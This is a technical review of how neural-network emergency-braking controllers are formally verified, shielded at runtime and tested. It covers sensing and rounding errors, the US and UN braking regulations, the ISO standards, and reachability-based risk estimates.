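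Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a common rule switches to the backup controller too late. The rule lets the untrusted controller continue as long as its predicted states are safe. Like the short look-ahead constraints discussed earlier, it can let the car enter the losing set before the backup takes over.

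A runtime monitor should check whether the car's next state is in a recoverable set, a set of safe states that the car never leaves under the backup controller, and switch to the backup if it is not. If the backup brakes at a constant deceleration b in front of a stationary obstacle, the states with d > v²/(2b) form such a set, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the car's speed. Switching before the car leaves this set is safe but can be earlier than necessary. For example, if the backup brakes at 4 m/s² and the network can brake at 8 m/s², the backup takes over about 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, although the network could still stop from 25 m.

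Miller and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to decide when to switch. It earned one point for each step in which the untrusted controller drove. To make a crash outweigh any possible reward, they set the penalty to at least

1/(γⁿ(1 − γ))

for a drive of n steps. With their discount factor γ = 0.995 and 150 steps, this is about 424 points, more than twice the largest total a drive could earn. They prove that the best switching rule under this reward is safe whenever a safe rule exists.

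In 100 cruise-control scenarios, the untrusted controller drove 65.3% of the time with learned switching, compared with 19.5% with reachability-based switching. Neither method had a failure. The untrusted controller was hand-written and always accelerated or braked as hard as possible, so a smoother learned controller might need fewer interventions under either method.

The learned switch is also much harder to verify than the controllers it could supervise. The switch for cruise control has 532,995 weights and constants, about 300 times as many as the learned emergency brake of Tran and colleagues. The theorem applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find. A hundred drives without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The braking formula is the better switch if the aim is to avoid verifying a neural network.

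### Is it still worth verifying the network?

A good shield makes the car's safety independent of the network. Engineers can then retrain the network without a new proof, or use one that is too large for any verifier, as camera-based networks often are. In simulation, a run-time check prevented every crash when Prebet and colleagues retested their first highway network. A shield is probably the easiest way to guarantee safe braking when distance and speed measurements are reliable and nothing is close behind the car.

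That guarantee depends on the same plant model as a proof about the network. If the car in the earlier example, closing at 12 m/s, has a gap of 15 m, the shield permits "idle" because 9 m will remain, which is just enough if the car brakes at 8 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the car needs 12 m and hits the lead car at a relative speed of 6 m/s. A model monitor doesn't help, because weak brakes don't affect the car's motion until it starts to brake. The remedy is to assume a lower b, which makes the shield intervene earlier on dry roads too.

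The fallback must be safe as well. Full braking is the best response to a stationary obstacle, but it can cause a collision if another car is close behind. In some traffic situations neither braking nor accelerating is certain to be safe, so a shield has no action to substitute that is certain to be safe. A shield also relies on sensor measurements, so it lets the car continue towards an obstacle that the sensors have missed.

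How often the shield intervenes depends on the network. *Towards Safe World Models* observes that a shield that frequently stops the car does not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness. It is therefore still useful to verify the network as well, since the team can then retrain or repair it where the shield would intervene. Kresse and colleagues mention that Davide Corsi and colleagues (2024) combine the two, using verification to find the regions where a shield needs to be active. ReachECO's repairs work much like a shield computed in advance, since they override the original controller only in fixed cells.

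### Training a controller that is easier to verify

If the over-approximation is to blame, a team can also train a controller that the verifier can analyse more precisely. Two networks that drive identically can differ greatly in this respect. In the one-unit braking example, the deceleration was max(0, s), where s = v − d/4 lay between −1.25 and 1.25. The network

max(0, 10s) − max(0, 9s)

computes exactly the same deceleration. But interval arithmetic treats its two terms as independent and gives a range from −11.25 to 12.5 m/s², compared with 0 to 1.25 m/s² for the single unit. A verifier that uses these ranges might prove one network safe and return "unknown" for the other.

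*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) adds the verifier's boxes of reachable states to the training objective. At every training iteration, the method computes a box for each step of the drive and penalises boxes that overlap an obstacle, lie far from the goal or have a large volume. Because the calculation is differentiable, training can adjust the network's weights to shrink or move the boxes.

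Researchers tested this training method on a simple vehicle that had to pass two obstacles. With a linear controller, the simulated paths avoided both obstacles, but the computed boxes overlapped one, so the proof failed. A network with 64 ReLU units, trained with the same method, reached the goal in 24 steps with every box clear of the obstacles. In another test, the researchers varied only the weight of the volume penalty. The two resulting controllers drove almost identically, but the one trained with the higher weight had much tighter boxes.

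A further term penalises changes in the boxes towards the end of the drive. In one example, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, which made the step 22 box an invariant and extended the proof to unlimited time. Training may fail to satisfy these penalties, so the finished controller still needs a proof.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) combine such a penalty with an ordinary reward and train the controller to be provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on. The method stores starting regions that came close to a violation at earlier steps, so that later training does not undo earlier progress. It trains separate controllers for any regions that remain unproved at the end.

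The team compared this with six other methods for safe reinforcement learning:

| Problem | Steps proved, new method | Steps proved, best other method | Reward, new method | Reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a lane | 80 | 8 | 214 | 326–383 |
| Avoiding five moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287–393 |

The number of steps is the longest horizon for which a method could prove every starting state safe. In the lane problem, the other controllers were safe from more than 99.9% of sampled starting states, yet none had a proof beyond eight steps. The new method's proof was longer, but its reward was at least a third lower. For the moving obstacles, the new method had both the longest proof and the highest reward, using two controllers for different starting states. The team simulated 500 steps from each of ten million sampled starting states and found no violations by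 the new method in either problem. The proofs cover only the first 80 or 50 of those steps, and they apply to neural-network approximations of the vehicle's motion.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) speed up this kind of calculation by running it in parallel. They use it to train both controllers and learned plant models, and evaluate it on problems with up to 72 dimensions, including on robot hardware. None of these studies trained an emergency brake, but the results suggest that it would be sensible to add a penalty on the size of the boxes to a brake's training.

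Changing the controller's design can also help. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove that a spacecraft makes progress towards another that it must dock with. They used k-induction, which checks a property over k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state, so the proof does not depend on how the spacecraft reached that state. The property was that after k steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. The speed cannot keep falling for ever, so the spacecraft must eventually move closer.

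The original network had two layers of 256 units. Verification was slow, and in many regions the team found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round. They then made several changes:

- They reduced each layer to 20 units and replaced the smooth units with ReLUs.
- They measured distance in the reward as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, which is piecewise linear and matches the property to be proved.
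- They removed the current speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs, leaving only the positions and the two components of velocity.
- They started training episodes within 5 m of the target instead of 150 m.

The new controller flew more directly. The team divided the states within 25 m in each direction into 71 regions and proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The team changed the network, the reward and the task together, so the study does not show which change helped most. It also does not prove that the spacecraft will dock, since the spacecraft could move closer for a while and then drift away.

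The problem is simpler for a brake. If the speed always falls by at least a fixed amount within k commands while the car is moving, the car must eventually stop. Proving that the speed falls this way would rule out a controller that lets the car creep forward for ever. The proof would be easier for a controller that brakes steadily from the start than for one that coasts for several seconds first, because coasting increases the number of commands, k, that the verifier has to analyse.

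## What must be shown beyond the proof before a braking system is approved?

A brake controller on the road receives only an estimate of the distance to an obstacle, from a camera, a radar or a laser scanner. The estimate arrives late and contains errors, and sometimes the sensor misses the obstacle altogether. Most of the proofs described so far assume exact distances and speeds. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions that such proofs usually make, which are that the controller knows its surroundings, that the designer knows what every road user might do, and that the model of the vehicle's motion is accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a car provably stops before a stop sign at position m, but a real car has to work out m from its sensor data.

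### What a sensing error costs

Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and there is a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. With exact measurements and no delay, the car can stop from up to √(2 × 8 × 50) = 28.3 m/s. If the sensor may read up to 5% too long, a reading of 50 m can mean a true distance of 47.6 m, and the highest safe speed drops to 27.6 m/s. If the sensor is exact but takes 0.2 s to detect the obstacle, the car covers another 0.2v metres before it brakes. The highest safe speed then solves

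0.2v + v²/16 = 50

which gives 26.7 m/s. The table shows the highest safe speeds for three distances, in m/s.

| Measured distance | Exact | Reads up to 5% long | 0.2 s delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 17.9 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 50 m | 28.3 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 26.0 |
| 100 m | 40.0 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 37.5 |

At any distance, the 5% error lowers the safe speed by 2.4%, and the 0.2 s delay lowers it by about 1.6 m/s, the speed the car would have lost by braking during the delay. The delay therefore has the larger effect at road speeds.

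A controller that ignores these effects and brakes at the last moment can hit the obstacle. If the car in the example starts at 28.3 m/s, the distance error causes an impact at 6.2 m/s, and the delay causes one at 9.5 m/s. A proof can allow for both, but only if someone knows how large the error and the delay can be.

### Proofs that allow for a bounded error

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the error stays within known bounds and always takes the worst value. If x is the true state and e the error, the controller acts on x + e, and the closed loop becomes

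x′ = f(x, π(x + e))

Each state's score is the closest the vehicle can come to the unsafe set within the horizon under the worst errors. If the score is positive, no permitted sequence of errors leads to a violation. The method computes the scores on a grid of states. It starts at the end of the horizon, where the score is the current distance to the unsafe set, and works backwards in small time steps.

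In each state, the method has to find the worst error. It can do this exactly for a simple formula. For a neural network, it uses alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the commands the network could issue for any estimate within the error bounds, then assumes the worst of these commands. For example, the one-unit brake controller from the section on reachable sets brakes at max(0, v − d/4). If the car is 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and the distance may be off by 1 m, the command lies between 4.75 and 5.25 m/s², and the method assumes 4.75.

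The first example in Lin and colleagues' study, which did not test a brake, is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. It steers by a network's estimates of its position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on test images and widened the error bounds until the aircraft might leave the runway within 20 seconds. The proof succeeded with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors. At 99.7% the original controller failed, while some controllers with different steering gains remained safe.

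About one image in 300 therefore has an error outside the proved bounds. A single bad image won't necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs. The measured errors also came from a flight simulator, so a real camera would need its own measurements.

Random testing is a poor substitute for this calculation. In a second example, a rover's position error grows while its headlights are off. The team simulated 10,000 drives from each grid state with random errors and still missed many unsafe states that the calculation found. Random errors tend to cancel out, but the worst errors keep pushing the vehicle in the same direction. A distance sensor that always overestimates affects braking in the same way.

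With 100 values for each variable, the grid has only 10,000 states for an emergency brake, but a trillion for the six-variable cruise-control plant.

### Replacing the camera with a network

Another approach, which Cai and colleagues also used, is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. Geng and colleagues train theirs to generate a 96 × 96 image from the car's distance and speed alone. Training penalises wrong pixels, especially those that affect the brake command. It also penalises images that make the controller brake differently than the camera's image would.

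In one braking test, the car starts 6 to 8 m from a stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, with some uncertainty about the strength of its brakes. It must not touch the vehicle, and after two seconds it must be within 3.5 m of it. With 800 seconds of computing time, the verification method classified 44% of the starting set as either safe or unsafe. It left 56% undecided, compared with 61 to 96% for the alternatives tested. On average, the image network and the controller accounted for 78% of the over-approximation, and the car's motion accounted for the rest.

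These verdicts apply only to the loop with generated images. Geng and colleagues compared it with a loop that used recorded camera frames from the CARLA simulator, and the states differed on average by 4.45% of their range. If the distance ranges over 8 m, the average difference in distance is about 36 cm. The largest difference could be greater, so adding 36 cm to the stopping distance would not make the proof valid for the camera. Geng and colleagues leave a statistical bound on the difference to future work.

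### Verified controllers that crashed

An older study, *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), ran verified controllers outside the simulator. The team trained networks to steer a small racing car through a hallway at up to 2.4 m/s. The car carries a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance along 1,081 laser rays. The team wrote a formula for the length of each ray, given the positions of the car and the walls, and verified that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds.

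The verification tool, Verisig, could handle about 40 rays. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each combination of possible hits separately. Current tools are much faster, so this limit does not show how many rays they can handle, but the road tests revealed a problem that a faster tool would not solve.

The team tested 12 networks, each with 21 rays, in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Verisig had proved ten of them safe. The team ran each network ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unchanged.

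| Networks | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 10 of 100 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
| Two not verified | 1 of 20 runs | 12 of 20 runs |

When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction. The formula for the rays did not account for this. One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway, while one of the unverified networks crashed in two.

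The proofs still gave some indication of how the networks would drive in reality. Verisig had to divide the starting positions into thin slices, and networks that needed thinner slices were more sensitive to their inputs. Networks that it could verify with 0.5 cm slices finished 52 of 70 runs in the unchanged hallway, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2 cm slices. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but they could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

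A missing ray is worse for braking than a 5% error because the obstacle disappears from the controller's input. An error bound of a few per cent doesn't cover this case, so a proof has to include missed detections explicitly, for example by assuming a limit on how many scans in a row can miss the obstacle.

### Which missed detections cause a crash

Many missed detections are harmless, so it helps to know which ones to worry about. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, searched for the harmful ones in a simulated emergency brake. Its radar measures distances of up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a network that recognises cars in camera images. The search works as follows:

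1. Simulate stops from speeds of up to 40 mph and distances of up to 60 m, first with a network that is always right and then with one that is always wrong.
2. Keep the starting states that are safe with the perfect network and lead to a crash with the useless one. In all other states, the network's answer makes no difference.
3. Search for images at these distances that the real network misclassifies, and simulate the stop with each of them.

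In a test on 1,000 generated road images with different car positions and brightness levels, the image classifier AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. At 25 mph, such a miss caused a collision from 40 m but not from 45 m. At 27 mph and 45 m, the car crashed when the obstacle was in the middle of the image but stopped safely when it was at the side. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, which was harmless because the radar covers that distance.

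Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety. In a second simulator, the team trained a network to detect cows on the road. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images the search found led to a collision.

The crash states do not apply to real cars. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs less than 8 m to stop from 25 mph, so the radar alone would leave plenty of room. At that deceleration, 30 m is enough to stop from 21.9 m/s (79 km/h), faster than any starting speed in the study. The simulated car must have braked much later or more gently.

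The same calculation shows how to limit the evidence needed about the camera network. If a car's radar and brakes are sufficient up to some speed, a proof for those speeds can treat the network as always wrong. The manufacturer then needs evidence about the network only for higher speeds. Dreossi and colleagues propose replacing the simulations in their search with a sound verifier, which would turn the search into a proof.

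### From real numbers to machine code

Most proofs ignore the rounding in a car's processor, which is usually tiny. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring values near a distance of 97 m are about 8 micrometres apart, too small a gap to affect braking. In 16-bit formats, which make networks faster, they are 6 cm or 50 cm apart, depending on the format.

Rounding can also overturn a proof completely. Consider a network with two units in sequence:

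h = max(0, s + 100,000,000)

u = max(0, h − 100,000,000)

Suppose a controller computes the brake command u as (100 million + s) − 100 million, where s is a positive number that measures how urgently the car needs to brake. In exact arithmetic u = s, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the car brakes. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring values near 100 million are 8 apart. If s is less than 4, the sum in brackets rounds back to 100 million, so u is zero and the car does not brake.

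Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so a verifier's verdict may hold on one processor and fail on another. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed networks for which a verifier returned wrong results because of rounding. They also found inputs on which an ordinary trained network violated a property that a complete verifier had declared true. In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks whose behavior changes with the order and precision of the processor's calculations. All the verifiers they tested gave unsound verdicts for these networks. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but somebody could build one deliberately.

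For a small brake network with ordinary weights and 32-bit arithmetic, a margin of a few millimetres would probably cover the rounding error, but someone still has to calculate it for the processor in the car. Proofs that rely on an invariant need this margin most, because full braking from the edge of the invariant leaves no room for error.

For simpler components, verified code generation extends the proof about the model to the machine code. VeriPhy, a tool that Brandon Bohrer and colleagues published in 2018, translates a model proved in KeYmaera X into machine code. It replaces real numbers with intervals of machine numbers and proves that the translation preserves the safety guarantee. The resulting program checks each command from an untrusted controller and falls back on a safe controller if the check fails, so the network needs no verified translation.

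Proofs about code are also becoming easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Similar proofs could show that brake software never reads the wrong memory, but not that the vehicle model is right.

### What regulators test

Regulators examine braking systems mainly by driving cars at targets. The US standard is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), it requires automatic emergency braking, pedestrian braking and forward collision warning on all new light vehicles. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* lists the main requirements:

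- The car must avoid all contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.
- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.

In the test procedure, the car has to stop on its own at speeds up to 80 km/h. From 70 to 100 km/h, the testers also apply the brakes gently, like a driver who reacts to the warning but brakes too little. Two further tests check for needless braking, which collision-avoidance proofs do not cover. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and must not brake hard in either.

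UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, requires a passenger car to avoid a stationary car at up to 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, the car may still hit the target at up to 35 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², a car stops in 7.7 m from 40 km/h and in 31 m from 80 km/h. A car built for the US test at 80 km/h therefore has to start full braking four times as far away, when a driver might still steer around the obstacle.

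The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents large carmakers, sued in January 2025 to overturn the US braking standard. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the group considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and expects it to make cars brake unpredictably. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and cost $354 million a year.

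When NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking standard in 2024, its deputy administrator called the technology "mature enough to require it in all new cars and light trucks". On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed a two-year delay. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, quotes the agency's head as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that agency tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

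The proposal would move the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 and give small-volume manufacturers until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although the headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the extension as settled. The article adds that the proposal includes procedures to verify that a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver.

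The problems in low light suggest that sensing limits current systems more than braking decisions do. A proof that assumes exact distances would not help a car pass these tests.

Under both regulations, a car with a formally verified controller has to pass the same braking tests on the track as any other car. Under the UN system, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them afterwards and order a recall.

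### What the ISO standards ask for

Manufacturers also follow International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards on how to develop a system. None of the three main standards requires a formal proof.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a software error that suppresses the brake command. It assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D for the greatest risk. For software at levels C and D, the standard recommends formal verification, but it recommends inspection and static analysis of the code more strongly. A proof that the code computes the right command fits this framework well.

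ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera does not recognise an overturned lorry. Manufacturers following it look for dangerous situations, including ones nobody has thought of, mostly through analysis, simulation and driving. A proof that assumes a bounded sensing error can support the claim that a known situation is safe, but it cannot reveal situations that the model leaves out, such as the reflections that misled the racing car.

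ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, requires a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a component based on machine learning meets its safety requirements. A verified property of a brake network could be part of that evidence, alongside data about how developers trained and tested the network.

### From reachable sets to a risk rating

A verdict of "unsafe" is of limited use for a risk rating, which depends on how bad a crash would be and how often the situation occurs. In *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017) used reachability to calculate both for emergency braking with two and three cars.

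The tool DryVR treats the vehicle model as a black box that it can only simulate. From sample runs, it estimates how quickly two runs that start close together can drift apart. It then widens each simulated run by this amount, so the result should contain all runs from nearby starts. If the cars' sets of positions stay at least 2 m apart, the situation counts as safe. Otherwise, the tool calculates an upper limit on the impact speed.

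In the main example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the car in front brakes gently. The gap is between 40 and 50 m, and the follower starts to brake after a reaction time of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. The team divided these ranges into 170 combinations of gap and reaction time and found the worst impact speed for each, which took 3 to 5 seconds of computing per combination. For a gap of 40 to 41 m and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the worst impact speed was 17.5 m/s.

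They then multiplied each speed by the probability of its combination of gap and reaction time. For example, a gap of 41 to 42 m had a probability of 0.19 and a reaction time of 1.0 to 1.1 seconds had a probability of 0.139, so if the two are independent, they occur together with a probability of 0.026. The products summed to 2.86 m/s, which the team proposed as a measure of risk.

Such an average can hide severe crashes. A 16% chance of a crash at 17.5 m/s gives almost the same average as a bump at 2.8 m/s that is sure to happen, but the first can kill. Following distance and reaction time may also not be independent, because an inattentive driver may both follow too closely and react late. The impact speeds for each combination are therefore more useful than their sum.

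An ASIL depends on more than these two quantities. ISO 26262 bases it on how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in the situation, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The standard applies to faults, while the reaction times in this study describe normal human drivers. Reachability analysis fits the standard better if the follower's delay represents a fault, such as a brake command that arrives half a second late. The limit on the impact speed then helps determine the severity.

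The limit is only as reliable as the learned estimate of the drift between runs. By the team's formula, 50 sample runs give 95% confidence that this estimate is too small for at most 6% of starting conditions. Fan and colleagues found that a few dozen runs were nearly always enough in practice, but this evidence is weaker than a proof.

The three-car case also shows that a test with a single target can underestimate the gap needed. With reaction times of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds at 22 m/s, two cars needed a gap of more than 44 m. Three cars in a row needed gaps of more than 47 and 49 m.

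### Proofs, track tests and accident data

A track test covers only a few speeds and positions. The second highway network of Prebet and colleagues passed every test run but could still fail at speeds and positions in between. A proof covers those cases, as well as failures too rare for any test to find. The US has roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

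Software updates strengthen the argument for proof. Fulton and colleagues point out that a purely statistical safety case has to start again after even a slight change. By contrast, Teuber and colleagues needed about two minutes to check a retrained cruise-control network against a condition they had already proved.

The argument for track tests is that they include what the model omits. They use real tyres, brakes, sensors and software, so they can expose a wrong unit or a deflected laser ray that nobody anticipated. Accident data also cover ordinary traffic. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as the same models without them. A proof could not have produced that figure, because it depends on how people drive and how often the sensors work.

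Tests are also the only source for the values assumed in a proof. A manufacturer could measure the braking deceleration, the delay and the sensing error on the track, use the worst values in the proof, and rely on the proof for speeds and distances between those tested. An approval authority would then have to check that the values in the proof match those from the tests.

Brake regulations already supply one of these values. The US brake standard, FMVSS 135, limits the stopping distance of a car from V km/h to

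0.10V + 0.0060V²

metres, or 70 m from 100 km/h. This corresponds to a delay of 0.36 s followed by braking at 6.4 m/s². Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal from June 2026 under which, for driverless cars without pedals, the distance would count from the moment the electronic brake command is sent. The test would then measure exactly what a plant model has to predict, including the lag of the brakes. By the formula in Tran and colleagues' emergency-braking study, a car stops from 100 km/h in 31 m. A car could meet the legal limit with more than twice that distance, and the proof would not apply to it.
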